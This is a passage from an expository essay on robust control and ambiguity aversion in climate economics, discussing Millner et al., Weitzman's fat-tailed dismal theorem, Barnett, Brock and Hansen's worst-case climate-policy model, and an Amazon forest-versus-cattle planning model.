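where p(m) is the weight on distribution m and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, she is an ordinary Bayesian. If it curves downwards, she dislikes policies whose expected utility depends heavily on which distribution is right. At her best policy, she behaves like a Bayesian with the weights

shifted weight on m ∝ p(m) × φ′(EU(m)).

The slope φ′ is larger where expected utility is lower, so the weights shift towards the distributions under which the policy does worst.

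If φ(u) = −exp(−u/ξ), these weights are the exponential weights from the flood example, so an adversary who faces an entropy penalty for changing the weights is a special case of this model. Millner and colleagues criticise robust control for assuming the most extreme aversion to ambiguity. This criticism is fair when the adversary can choose freely from a set, but not when it faces a penalty.

They chose a power function for φ. With a relative risk aversion of 2, utility is negative and the shifted weight is proportional to p(m) × (−EU(m))^γ, where γ measures ambiguity aversion. Their main case used γ = 10, the top of a range that other economists had derived from choices in laboratory experiments.

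The planner compares two fixed policies in DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. One is business as usual, and the other aims to hold carbon dioxide at twice its pre-industrial level. Millner and colleagues expressed the benefit of the second policy as a percentage increase in a constant level of consumption. They also tried two damage functions, which relate warming to lost economic output. Warming of 5°C costs 6.5% of output under DICE's own function and 25% under a steeper one proposed by the economist Martin Weitzman. The two functions agree closely up to about 2.5°C, but at 10°C they imply losses of roughly 22% and 96%.

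With steep damages and a very low discount rate, the policy was worth about 20% of consumption to a planner with no aversion to ambiguity and about 45% to one with γ = 10. With DICE's damages, ambiguity aversion made little difference. So the conflict between the climate studies matters only if extreme warming is very harmful, and there are hardly any data on that. The planner is unsure about climate sensitivity but not about damages, and inspecting her weights on the 20 distributions would not reveal how much the results depend on the damage function.

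Aversion to ambiguity may lead to more or less abatement, as Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) noted in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, an earlier version of their paper. In the published version, they proved that it leads to more if the models with the lowest expected utility are also those in which further emissions cuts help most. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity probably satisfies this condition, but uncertainty about the cost of clean technology can favour less abatement. Millner and colleagues expect the effect of uncertainty about climate sensitivity to dominate, since even a cost of 10% of world output would be small compared with a lasting global catastrophe.

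### The weights they did not print

Millner and colleagues define the shifted weights but do not report their values, and the formula allows a wide range. Suppose 19 of the distributions give the same expected utility and the remaining one gives a lower value. With γ = 10, that distribution's weight would be as follows.

| Fall in constant consumption equivalent to the lower expected utility | Shifted weight on that distribution |
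|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 9% | 12% |
| 33% | 75% |
| 50% | 98% |

The figure of 45% could therefore reflect a mild tilt across all 20 distributions or almost complete reliance on one. Good's test cannot be applied without knowing the weights. A reader who knew that a single study had most of the weight could look up its data and prior. If the study's long tail came mainly from a prior that treated 2°C and 9°C as equally likely, a climate scientist might reasonably reject it.

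One set of weights would not be enough, because the weights depend on the policy. Business as usual exposes the planner to more warming, so its weights are probably more extreme than those for the policy that limits carbon dioxide. As γ becomes very large, Millner and colleagues' measure compares the worst distribution for one policy with the worst for the other, and the two may differ. Millner and colleagues also ran a version with a separate set of weights for each period, in which the planner never learns which distribution is right.

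The missing weights matter more for deciding how much to spend than for choosing between these two policies, because the planner prefers to limit carbon dioxide even with equal weights. Heal and Millner (2015) note in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?* that in the limit the worst distributions can receive all the weight, so a large valuation should come with a list of the distributions used to produce it.

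### Fat tails

Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the extreme upper end of any such distribution matters most. A distribution has a *fat tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he compared two distributions for climate sensitivity that both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is less than one in a million under the thin-tailed normal distribution, but 1.4% under the fat-tailed Pareto distribution. Past observations provide little evidence about which is right, because they include nothing like 10°C of warming.

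Weitzman gave a general reason to expect fat tails. Suppose consumption growth between now and the distant future is normally distributed with an unknown standard deviation. An economist estimates the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, starting from a standard prior that favours no particular scale. Averaging over the possible standard deviations turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tail falls only as a power of the distance from the centre. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it fall exponentially.

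Weitzman then asked how much present consumption people would give up for one guaranteed unit of future consumption. The answer is proportional to the expected value of marginal utility, C^(−η), where C is future consumption relative to today's and η is relative risk aversion. As C approaches zero, marginal utility rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value is infinite. Weitzman called this result the *dismal theorem*. The planner is an ordinary Bayesian who is uncertain about a standard deviation, so the result involves no adversary.

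### When there is no worst case to display

A robust planner can run into the same problem sooner. The exponential formula gives the worst-case weights only up to a constant. To make them add up to one, the analyst divides by

Z = baseline expectation of exp(−U/ξ).

If Z is infinite, this step is impossible and the worst case does not exist. The adversary can always move some probability further into the tail and lower the planner's utility by more than the extra penalty.

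Whether Z is finite depends on how quickly the probability of large losses falls. Z is finite for every ξ if losses have an upper limit or are normally distributed. If losses have an exponential tail with mean m, Z is finite only when ξ is greater than m, so the worst-case model is no longer defined once an analyst lowers ξ to m. If the tail falls as a power of the loss, Z is infinite for every ξ.

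Whether Z is finite also depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, Z is the expected value of C^(−1/ξ), which is Weitzman's expression with 1/ξ in place of η. With a relative risk aversion of 2, utility is −1/C and Z is the expected value of e^(1/(ξC)), which is infinite even if consumption growth is normally distributed. An ordinary Bayesian with the same utility function and distribution would get a finite expected utility.

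Suppose that each degree of climate sensitivity lowers utility by one unit, up to a maximum loss set by the analyst, and that ξ is 2. One baseline is a normal distribution with Weitzman's two probabilities. The other is identical below 3°C, but above 3°C the chance of exceeding s degrees is 0.5 × (3/s)³, which is very close to his Pareto distribution.

| Maximum loss | Expected loss, fat-tailed baseline | Average worst-case loss, thin tail | Average worst-case loss, fat tail | Worst-case chance of at least 10°C, fat tail |
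|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 23% |
| 20 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 17.4 | 89% |
| 30 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 29.3 | 99.7% |
| None | 3.2 | 4.0 | no worst case | no worst case |

The upper limit almost entirely determines the results for a robust planner with a fat tail. It has little effect for a robust planner with a thin tail, or for an ordinary Bayesian even with a fat one. In the robust, fat-tailed case, raising the limit from 20 to 30 reduces the baseline probability of reaching it by a factor of 3.4 but multiplies the exponential factor at the limit by 148. With a larger ξ, the limit must be higher before it dominates, but a high enough limit still will.

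Better evidence helps only a little. In 2021 the IPCC considered it very likely that climate sensitivity was between 2°C and 5°C. If we take this to mean a 5% chance of more than 5°C, a Pareto tail with the same median gives a 0.2% chance of at least 10°C, about a sixth of the earlier figure. But the tail still falls as a power, so Z is still infinite unless the loss is limited. With a maximum loss of 30, the worst-case probability of a climate sensitivity of 30°C or more is still above one half.

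Weitzman avoided an infinite result by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he derived from the *value of a statistical life*. Economists calculate this value from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If people would pay £1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk, the value is £10 million. Weitzman applied the idea to civilisation. If λ is this value as a multiple of annual consumption, ruin lowers utility by λ units. One unit is a year's consumption, valued at the benefit per pound of a small increase in present consumption.

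Suppose that ruin has a baseline probability of one in a million, consumption otherwise stays at today's level, and ξ is 10. The adversary multiplies the odds of ruin by exp(λ/10). In his 2009 paper, Weitzman suggested a λ of about 100 for an individual, which makes the worst-case probability of ruin 2%. In his 2011 paper, he put the value of a statistical life at about 200 years' income, which implies a λ of about 200 and raises the probability to 99.8%. He thought that λ for civilisation might be much higher and hoped to estimate it only to within a factor of about ten, so a published worst case of this kind would mostly reflect a guess about λ.

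### The objections and Weitzman's replies

Nordhaus (2010) argued that the dismal theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and risk aversion. This is correct, since the theorem needs both a fat tail and marginal utility that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Other critics thought an infinite answer showed the model was wrong, because society would not give up everything to avoid a small risk.

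Weitzman agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but called infinity "a side show". An economist can remove it by truncating the distribution, choosing a different prior or putting a floor under consumption, but will then get a large finite number that depends on how she did it. He seems to be right, and the table above shows the same problem for a robust planner. However, his own result also depends on his choice of prior. In a footnote to the 2009 paper, he acknowledged that a prior that falls fast enough at high standard deviations would make the answer finite, although the answer would then depend heavily on that prior.

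Another critique, *Keys to Economics of Global Warming*, objected that Weitzman treated all scenarios as equally likely and assumed that governments would do nothing to control emissions. The first objection has some basis, because he gave equal credibility to 22 studies of climate sensitivity and called his tail probabilities extremely crude. The second is less accurate, because his figures assumed that policies would tighten gradually.

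A more promising version of this objection is that governments would act faster if they saw a catastrophe coming. Weitzman replied that they might still act too late. He calculated that if carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be around 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialisation. This is a strong argument against waiting for proof, but we can't infer from it how bad the worst outcome would be.

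Weitzman also argued that if a policymaker gives a 50% chance to a fat-tailed model and a 50% chance to a thin-tailed one, the fat-tailed model should have more influence because being wrong about it would do so much damage. He compared this to buying fire insurance when two equally credible advisers disagree about whether it is needed. The comparison supports buying some insurance, but a homeowner knows roughly how much there is to lose, and a climate policymaker does not. Weitzman conceded that fat tails are a reason for stronger climate policy but do not determine how much stronger it should be. He also listed other potential global catastrophes, including pandemics, asteroids and runaway computers, and society cannot spend most of its income on preventing each one.

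He advised publishing results for many different assumptions about extremes. A robust planner would therefore show the worst case for several maximum losses as well as several values of ξ. If doubling the maximum loss raises the worst-case probability of catastrophe from 23% to 89%, officials should examine the reasons for choosing that maximum before they debate whether either probability is plausible.

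## Carbon emissions and green research: a published worst case, figure by figure

Millner and colleagues did not report the weights that would have let a reader judge how pessimistic their planner was. In the 2026 revision of *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues, including Hansen, report the worst case for each source of uncertainty and the policies that go with it. They describe the exercise as following the advice of robust Bayesians such as Good.

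### The planner and the two jumps

An imaginary planner runs a world economy that starts with output of $85 trillion a year. She divides output between consumption, ordinary investment and research into clean energy, and decides how much carbon to emit. Her utility is the logarithm of consumption after climate damage, and she discounts the future at 1% a year.

If she ignored the climate, she would emit about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Small cuts cost very little, but the cost rises with the cube of the cut, so halving emissions would cost about 6% of output and ending them would cost half of it. Warming starts at 1.1°C and rises roughly in proportion to total emissions.

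Two sudden events, which economists call *jumps*, can change the planner's situation. In one, she learns which of 20 damage curves correctly describes the harm from further warming. This news causes no immediate damage itself. It cannot come before warming reaches 1.5°C and is certain to come before 2.5°C. The curves differ only in curvature, which runs in equal steps from 0 to 0.33, and the baseline treats all 20 as equally likely. If the news comes at 2°C, warming of 3°C will reduce consumption by about 2% on the mildest curve and 17% on the steepest.

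The other jump is the arrival of a technology that lets the economy run without emissions at no extra cost. Warming and research then both stop. The chance of discovering the technology in any year is proportional to the stock of relevant knowledge and starts at about 1.5%. Research adds to that stock with diminishing returns, so quadrupling the budget only doubles the rate of new knowledge.

### What the adversary may change

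The planner has doubts about four things, which Barnett and colleagues call channels: the productivity of ordinary capital, the warming caused by each tonne of carbon, the damages, and the technology. The adversary can lower the average shock to capital or knowledge, as in the consumption models. For warming, the baseline gives equal weight to 144 climate models, each pairing one of nine carbon-cycle models with one of 16 temperature models. The adversary can change these weights but cannot add a model.

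For the two jumps, it follows a version of the exponential formula:

worst-case arrival rate = baseline arrival rate × exp(−gain in lifetime utility ÷ ξ).

The planner's lifetime utility is scaled so that a gain of 0.05 is worth about 5% more consumption forever. If the clean technology would bring a gain of that size, the adversary cuts its arrival rate to 61% of the baseline rate when ξ is 0.1 and to 37% when ξ is 0.05. News of a steep damage curve lowers utility, so the adversary makes such news more likely.

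Barnett and colleagues report results for ξ = ∞, which means no doubt about the model, and for ξ = 0.1 and 0.05. They set a separate penalty for the climate-model weights so that the average warming response initially shifts as much as it would if the adversary could distort temperature directly with the main ξ.

If we set those weights aside, a planner who trusted the baseline completely would make the same choices as these two doubtful planners if her relative risk aversion were 11 or 21. She would then give up about 5% or 7% of her wealth, respectively, to avoid a fair coin toss that would win or lose her 10% of it. Barnett and colleagues prefer to interpret ξ as doubt, which seems natural when nobody knows the probabilities.

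### The worst case and the policy

The table's first four rows describe the worst case, and the rest describe the planner's initial choices and valuations. The capital figures are the published shift in the average shock multiplied by the shock's standard deviation of 1% a year.

| | ξ = ∞ | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average warming per trillion tonnes of carbon | 1.86°C | 1.89°C | 1.95°C |
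| Average damage curvature | 0.167 | 0.211 | 0.274 |
| Chance that the technology arrives before the damage news | 60% | 47% | 22% |
| Reduction in capital growth, percentage points a year | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Research spending, share of output | 0.63% | 1.44% | 3.34% |
| Emissions, billion tonnes of carbon a year | 9.32 | 9.01 | 8.48 |
| Social cost of warming | 54.7 | 94.6 | 187.3 |

The social cost of warming is the harm from a small rise in temperature, measured in units of consumption. Under the dollar conversion in an earlier version of the paper (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2024), the last row corresponds to about $100, $175 and $350 per tonne of carbon, or $28, $48 and $95 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

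The warming response hardly changes. Even 1.95°C is well inside the 1.0–2.3°C range that the IPCC considered likely in 2021, so a climate scientist would have little reason to object to it.

The damage weights change much more. If the adversary's weights rise roughly exponentially with curvature, the five steepest curves get about 40% of the probability at ξ = 0.1 and 70% at ξ = 0.05, compared with 25% in the baseline. Barnett and colleagues call the shift at ξ = 0.05 "quite extreme", but it looks less dramatic in terms of losses. If the news comes at 2°C, the average curvatures in the table imply that 3°C of warming reduces consumption by 10% in the baseline, 12% at ξ = 0.1 and 15% at ξ = 0.05.

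The baseline loss of 10% is pessimistic compared with the damage functions that Millner and colleagues used, under both of which 3°C of warming reduces output by less than 3%. Only the mildest of the 20 curves here is that low. The higher figure has some support, since in 2024 Paul Waidelich and co-authors, whose work Barnett and colleagues cite, estimated a loss of about 10%. But a reader who looked only at how far the adversary had moved the weights would not notice how pessimistic the baseline was.

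The largest change is in the chance that the technology arrives before the damage news, which falls from 60% to 22%. The damage news is most likely to come after about 38 years at all three settings, so the fall comes mainly from a slower technology. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the planner at ξ = 0.05 spends five times as much on research. If spending stays at its initial level, the model's equations give the technology about a 56% chance of arriving within 38 years on the smaller budget, close to the published 60%, and about a 71% chance on the larger one. The worst-case model at ξ = 0.05 therefore lowers the chance to 22% from roughly 70%, a figure the paper does not report.

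Doubt affects research spending much more than it affects emissions. Between the first setting and the last, research spending rises from about $0.5 trillion a year to $2.8 trillion, while emissions fall by 9%. The planner also spends heavily before she knows how serious the damages will be. At ξ = 0.05, her median research spending is 5.9% of output just before the news about damages arrives. Just after it, the middle 80% of outcomes range from 0.4% to 9.5%, depending on which damage curve she faces.

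### One channel at a time

To find out which doubts matter most, Barnett and colleagues let the adversary distort one channel while the planner trusts the baseline for the other three. They then solve the whole problem again and compare the results with those from distorting all four channels at once.

| Doubts about | Research, ξ = 0.1 | Research, ξ = 0.05 | Social cost of warming, ξ = 0.1 | Social cost of warming, ξ = 0.05 |
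|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63% | 0.63% | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Warming response | 0.63% | 0.64% | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Damages | 0.67% | 0.71% | 57.1 | 59.5 |
| Capital productivity | 0.61% | 0.58% | 54.2 | 53.5 |
| Technology | 1.23% | 2.23% | 84.2 | 133.4 |
| All four | 1.44% | 3.34% | 94.6 | 187.3 |

Technology matters most because the discovery would stop the warming, make news about damage irrelevant and remove the cost of cutting emissions. An adversary who delays it prolongs all three problems.

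The comparison could mislead someone into dropping the other channels, because the channels interact. At ξ = 0.05, the four separate effects on the social cost of warming add up to 82, but the combined effect is 133. Interactions also account for about two-fifths of the increase in research spending, probably because steep damages are much worse for a planner who expects to wait a long time for the technology. In Barnett and colleagues' breakdown of the value of research, about 70% of the increase between ξ = ∞ and ξ = 0.05 comes from what extra knowledge and capital would be worth after the damage news. Doubts about damages may therefore matter a good deal once there are also doubts about technology. Switching off one channel at a time, starting from all four, would show how much, but the published tables do not include that comparison.

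The ranking also depends on how much freedom the adversary has in each channel. It can delay the technology almost indefinitely, but it cannot choose a damage curve steeper than the twentieth or a warming response above the highest of the 144. None of these distributions has a fat tail, so the worst case always exists without the arbitrary maximum loss that dominated the results in Weitzman's setting. For the same reason, the small effect of doubts about warming is weak evidence about the extreme climate sensitivities that worried him.

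The adversary cannot change some influential numbers. Barnett and colleagues assume that ending emissions without the new technology would cost half of output, a figure they describe as highly uncertain. Nordhaus's more recent work implies about a tenth. With that lower cost, research spending at the three settings of ξ is 0.31%, 0.45% and 0.64%. The planner with the strongest doubts then spends about as much as a planner with no doubts who faces the higher cost. This assumption therefore affects research spending about as much as the whole range of ξ does, but the displayed worst case does not include it.

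### Why research spending rises and then falls

The planner spends more on research when she becomes more pessimistic about its success. To explain this, Barnett and colleagues use a simpler version of the model with one known damage curve and doubts only about the technology. The median wait for the discovery is 33 years with no doubt, 43 years in the worst case at ξ = 0.1, and 66 years in the worst case at ξ = 0.05. If the doubtful planners kept their larger research budgets at the initial level, the baseline would imply waits of about 30 and 27 years, respectively. To lengthen the wait from 27 years to 66, the adversary has to cut the arrival rate by almost 80%.

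A lower chance of success makes research less attractive, but a more doubtful planner also sees a larger gain from a discovery. Life without the technology looks worse to that planner, while life after the discovery looks almost the same because the main source of doubt has gone.

The formula for the value of research combines the two forces. In any year, the value of a small increase in the arrival rate is proportional to

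ξ × [1 − exp(−gain ÷ ξ)].

When ξ is very large, this equals the gain. If the gain stayed at 0.05, the value would fall to 0.039 at ξ = 0.1 and 0.032 at ξ = 0.05. Spending rises in the model because the gain increases and because a planner who expects a longer search can benefit from a better arrival rate for more years.

However large the gain becomes, the expression can never exceed ξ. This limit eventually wins, as the results for the simpler model show.

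| ξ | Research spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 1.51% |
| 0.05 | 2.83% |
| 0.01 | 2.88% |
| 0.009 | 2.43% |
| 0.008 | 2.00% |
| 0.007 | 1.55% |

In the earlier version of the paper, Barnett and colleagues went as far as ξ = 0.005, where spending was 0.72%, slightly below its level when the planner has no doubt. Spending is low there because a planner that pessimistic thinks the research has almost no chance of success.

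These figures give a strong practical reason to publish the worst case along with the policy. Research spending is about 1.5% of output at both ξ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.007, so an official who saw only the budget could not tell which planner had proposed it. The median wait at ξ = 0.1 is 43 years, which a reasonable person might believe, but the expected wait at ξ = 0.007 would be far longer, and few people would accept it as a basis for a research programme.

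### Three papers and no rule for failing

Barnett and colleagues give two accounts of how to choose ξ. In the first, ξ describes how averse society is to uncertainty, so researchers should not set it themselves. In the second, inspecting the worst case helps to judge whether a given ξ is plausible, and they say that 0.05 and 0.1 produce distortions they "view as reasonable". They do not name any result that would have made them reject a value, and they do not run a detection test. The two accounts are also hard to combine, because if ξ is purely a matter of taste, an implausible worst case is no reason to change it.

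Their earlier papers came closer to a rule for choosing the penalty ξ. In Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2019), *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change*, the planner gives equal weight to a low and a high damage curve and is unsure how strongly temperature responds to emissions. The paper reports the adversary's weight on the low curve at 25-year intervals. It starts at 50% and is still 49% after 50 years, because the two curves agree until warming is well advanced, then falls to 41% after a century. The paper also reports the relative entropy at each date. It mentions detection error probabilities as a way to judge a penalty, but its main value of ξ was chosen "for sake of illustration".

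These weights look harmless, yet the adjustment for uncertainty made up roughly half of the social cost of carbon. The adversary also raised the warming response, especially in combination with high damages. The weights on the two damage curves don't show this change, but the authors also charted the warming distributions separately for each curve.

The 2019 model contained no clean technology, though Barnett and colleagues mentioned it as a possible extension that would bring a new source of uncertainty. That channel now dominates their results, but a reader who checked every probability they printed in 2019 would have found nothing about it. Sims had made the same complaint about monetary policy.

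*Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy* (Barnett, Brock and Hansen, 2021) contains the first comparison of channels, which covers the carbon cycle, temperature and damages. Green technology appears in a separate example. The paper also contains their clearest statement of what should count as failure. They wrote that if the altered probabilities appear too extreme, the penalty is not severe enough.

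They applied this rule by eye. After charting the damage weights for ξ = 5, 1 and 0.3, they called the chart for ξ = 0.3 "arguably extreme" and found the other two much harder to dismiss. They still reported emissions and carbon prices for all three.

ξ is on different scales in the two papers. In 2021, Barnett and colleagues measured lifetime utility in numbers 100 times as large, so their ξ of 5 corresponds to 0.05 in the 2026 paper, or a risk aversion of 21. Their ξ of 1 corresponds to 0.01, or a risk aversion of about 100. The mildest doubts in the 2021 paper are therefore as strong as the stronger of the two main settings in the 2026 paper. Because the models differ, doubts of that strength produced an unremarkable chart in 2021 but a "quite extreme" shift in the damage weights in 2026. As with the consumption models, a ξ that suits one model may not suit another. The contrast also raises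 a question about consistency, because the 2021 rule would seem to require a ξ larger than 0.05 in the new model.

The authors' standard for the climate models has also changed. In 2021, the adversary raised the average warming response by about 0.26°C per trillion tonnes, which they considered reasonable to entertain. The largest shift in the 2026 table is 0.09°C. Doubts about warming would have counted for more in the channel comparison under the earlier setting, but probably still far less than doubts about technology, since 0.26°C is only a 14% increase.

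### Would a detection test help?

The published figures are detailed enough for some simple tests. For capital, the formula from the consumption models applies directly. At ξ = 0.05, the average shock falls by 0.184 standard deviations, which gives a detection error probability of 26% for 50 years of annual data. At ξ = 0.1, the probability is 37%. Both are above the floors of 10% and 20% that economists have used.

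The test has almost no data on technology, because the discovery happens only once and it may take decades to find out whether it comes before the damage news. Suppose a statistician records only which event comes first. With the larger research budget, the technology has roughly a 70% chance of coming first under the baseline and a 22% chance under the worst case. She chooses the baseline if the technology comes first and the worst case if it does not. She will be wrong about 30% of the time if the baseline is true and 22% of the time if the worst case is true, which averages to a detection error probability of about 26%.

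This is weak reassurance, because even a more extreme worst case would pass a 10% floor on the detection error probability. If the adversary made it impossible for the technology to come first, the same test would still be wrong 30% of the time under the baseline and never under the worst case, giving a detection error probability of 15%. Recording the dates of the events would make the test somewhat more powerful, but nobody could run it before the policy had to be chosen. A detection test therefore does little to constrain beliefs about a unique event, and the planner has to rely on evidence from outside the model.

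### The 22% against outside evidence

The baseline needs the same scrutiny because the support for it is thin. Barnett and colleagues set the research parameters so that the technology is expected to arrive in about 30 to 50 years. They note that this fits proposals to reach carbon neutrality between 2050 and 2080, but those dates are goals that governments can miss. They also wanted research spending to peak below 0.5% of output, in line with the largest US research programmes, although spending in the simpler model starts at 0.75%. They chose the rate of diminishing returns for simplicity and ease of computation.

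Nuclear fusion, the paper's main example of a possible breakthrough, gives some reason for pessimism. Scientists have pursued it since the 1950s, and no plant yet sells electricity from it. Someone who knew only that 70 years of effort had not succeeded, and who initially treated all yearly rates of success as equally likely, would put the chance of success within the next 38 years at 38 ÷ (70 + 38), or 35%. That is closer to the worst case of 22% than to the baseline.

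The recent history of solar power suggests the opposite. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, faster than most forecasters had expected. But cheaper panels are not the jump in the model, which would have to eliminate the extra cost of clean production everywhere, including in steel, cement and aviation. Gradual progress like this would instead reduce the cost of cutting emissions, which the model holds fixed until the discovery. How likely the jump seems therefore depends on whether one pictures it as a single invention or as the last of many improvements.

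Evidence about warming also matters, because the 22% is the chance that the technology arrives before the damage news. The model starts at 1.1°C, the IPCC's estimate for the average of 2011–2020. By 2024, long-term warming had reached nearly 1.4°C. At the model's initial pace, that is about ten years ahead of schedule, so the damage news could also come about ten years sooner. If the technology has 28 years to arrive instead of 38, its baseline chance falls from 71% to about 53% on the larger budget. A later starting point might therefore explain part of the gap between 71% and 22%, without any extra pessimism about research.

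The remaining distance is harder to justify. The planner at ξ = 0.05 devotes 3.34% of world output to this one goal, while the world currently spends roughly 2% on research of every kind. Fusion's slow progress on a tiny fraction of that budget is weak evidence about what such an effort would achieve. A shortage of trained scientists or a physical obstacle that money cannot remove might be reasons for doubt, but a specialist would have to make that case. The 47% at ξ = 0.1 is much easier to accept. The baseline chance on that planner's budget is about 62%, so the adversary has lowered it by only 15 points.

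Specialists could help to settle this by estimating how likely the technology is to come before the damage news if research spending is 0.63%, 1.44% or 3.34% of output. Estimating the chance of a breakthrough by 2060 would not be enough, because that chance depends on how much the world spends. The specialists' estimates could then be compared with the baseline and worst-case chances at each level of spending, but Barnett and colleagues have published only the worst-case figure for the two larger budgets.

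## The Brazilian Amazon: a worst case built from measured data

Barnett and colleagues had little evidence on how fast clean-energy research would succeed. A planner choosing between cattle and forest in the Amazon has more evidence, because a census records what ranchers sell and satellites record how much wood the forest holds. *Carbon prices, forest conservation and reforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Assunção, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) builds a baseline from such measurements and then examines what the planner should do if the baseline is wrong.

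### Two productivities at 1,043 sites

Farms occupied about 15% of the Brazilian Amazon in 2017, and most of that land was pasture. The model divides the region into 1,043 sites, each about 67.5 km across. The planner decides how much of each site to give to cattle and how much to forest. Her choice depends mainly on the value of the cattle that a hectare produces each year and the amount of carbon dioxide that a hectare of mature forest holds.

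Clearing a hectare releases its carbon at once. If the planner lets the forest return, the land regains about half of its carbon in 15 years, three-quarters in 30 and 99% in a century. She earns revenue from cattle and pays a price for each tonne of net emissions. That price is Brazil's own valuation of a tonne plus any payment from abroad. Changing land use is costly, and more so if she does it quickly. She discounts the future at 2% a year.

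For cattle productivity, Assunção and colleagues used the 2017 agricultural census, which gives the value of animals sold for slaughter per hectare of pasture in 466 of the region's 540 municipalities. For carbon productivity, they averaged satellite estimates of biomass at 893,753 points that had stayed forested since at least 1985. They then regressed cattle productivity on climate, latitude, local cattle prices and distance to the state capital, and carbon productivity on climate and location. Both regressions also allow for local differences that these variables miss, between 70 river basins for cattle and 78 large blocks of land for carbon.

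Bayes' rule turns the two regressions into a posterior distribution for both productivities at every site. An ordinary Bayesian would plan with that posterior, but the robust planner treats it as a starting point that may be wrong, because it rests on a convenient choice of regression and prior and on extrapolation to places with no census figures. The carbon regression fits much better than the cattle regression. A site's carbon density typically differs from its prediction by about 13%, while a municipality's cattle revenue per hectare typically differs by a factor of about 1.5.

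### Computing the worst case by simulation

The adversary may reweight the possible values of the regression coefficients, with a penalty of ξ per unit of relative entropy, so the exponential formula from the flood example applies. But there are about 160 unknown coefficients, far too many to calculate a weight for every combination of values.

Assunção and colleagues draw random samples instead. Standard Bayesian software draws parameter values in proportion to prior × likelihood. Assunção and colleagues add −(planner's payoff)/ξ to the log-likelihood and run the software as usual. The added term acts like one more observation, making parameter values that give the planner a low payoff more probable. The software uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a set of coefficients as the position of a particle rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the probable values. The particle can travel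 a long way between draws without leaving the plausible region.

The worst case depends on the land plan, and the plan depends on the worst case, so they alternate between the two.

1. Find the best plan for the current average productivities. The averages are enough because, for a given plan, the payoff is linear in the productivities.
2. Draw samples from the worst case for that plan, and calculate the new averages.
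3. Move the old averages a quarter of the way towards the new ones, and repeat until no site's average changes by more than 0.5%.

### Which probabilities move

With no payment from abroad, the planner clears more forest, and the worst case mainly lowers cattle productivity. It also slightly raises the forest's carbon content, because a planner who is clearing land has to pay for more emissions if the trees hold more carbon. With a payment of $15 a tonne, the planner restores forest instead, and the worst case mainly lowers the forest's carbon content. Like the flood probabilities, these shifts are not forecasts.

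The shifts also vary greatly between sites, and some sites hardly change. Low cattle productivity at a site does direct harm only if the planner keeps cattle there. But the adversary changes coefficients that many sites share, so it cannot lower one site's productivity without affecting others in the same river basin.

Assunção and colleagues chart the baseline and worst-case distributions for four sites, those with the largest shift in each productivity at payments of zero and $15. They also map all 1,043 sites, but only by the rank of their shifts, so a reader can't tell whether the distribution for the site ranked 500th shifted by 10% or by 0.1%.

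### The emission price behind past deforestation

To find how Brazil valued emissions, Assunção and colleagues started the model in 1995 with actual cattle prices and looked for the emission price at which modelled deforestation by 2008 matched the actual amount. That price is $6.8 a tonne with no doubts about the model. It falls to $5.6 when ξ is 2, $4.8 when ξ is 1 and $2.8 when ξ is 0.5.

The price falls because a planner who doubts that cattle are productive has less reason to clear land. If she still cleared as much as Brazil did, she must have put a lower price on emissions. *Emission Prices, Biomass, and Biodiversity in Tropical Forests* (Hansen and Scheinkman, 2025), an earlier account of the project, gave prices of $6.6 without doubts and $4.5 with ξ at 5. In the 2026 version, even a ξ of 2 has a smaller effect.

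### A payment of $25 a tonne

The table compares a planner who trusts the baseline with one whose ξ is 1. Carbon dioxide amounts include other greenhouse gases, converted to their carbon dioxide equivalent, and negative amounts are net emissions.

| | No doubt | ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's own emission price | $6.8 | $4.8 |
| Net capture over 15 years, no payment (billion tonnes) | −12.1 | −10.7 |
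| Net capture over 30 years, no payment | −14.7 | −16.9 |
| Net capture over 15 years, $25 payment | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Net capture over 30 years, $25 payment | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Discounted payments over 30 years | $344 billion | $334 billion |
| Value of cattle output, no payment | $376 billion | $285 billion |
| Value of cattle output, $25 payment | $16 billion | $18 billion |
| Planner's total value, no payment | $261 billion | $190 billion |
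| Planner's total value, $25 payment | $525 billion | $482 billion |

Without a payment, farmland expands from 15% to about 20% of the region. With a payment of $25 a tonne, ranching almost disappears and the forest returns, whether or not the planner has doubts. The buyers pay only for net capture, but the payment also prevents the emissions that would have happened otherwise. If the planner has no doubts, the buyers pay for 17.8 billion tonnes, and net emissions are 32.5 billion tonnes lower than without the payment. Each tonne of that reduction therefore costs them $13.7, compared with $12.7 if the planner has doubts.

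Doubt makes so little difference at $25 because it lowers the planner's values for both cattle and carbon, and these effects largely cancel. Suppose a hectare of forest holds 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and clearing it would bring in $3,400 from cattle. At $6.8 a tonne the emissions would also cost $3,400, so a planner without doubts would be indifferent. A doubtful planner who values the cattle at only $2,400 would be indifferent at $4.8 a tonne. If both are offered another $25 a tonne, the first compares $15,900 for carbon with $3,400 for cattle, and the second compares $14,900 with $2,400. Both prefer the forest by $12,500, which is the added payment for 500 tonnes.

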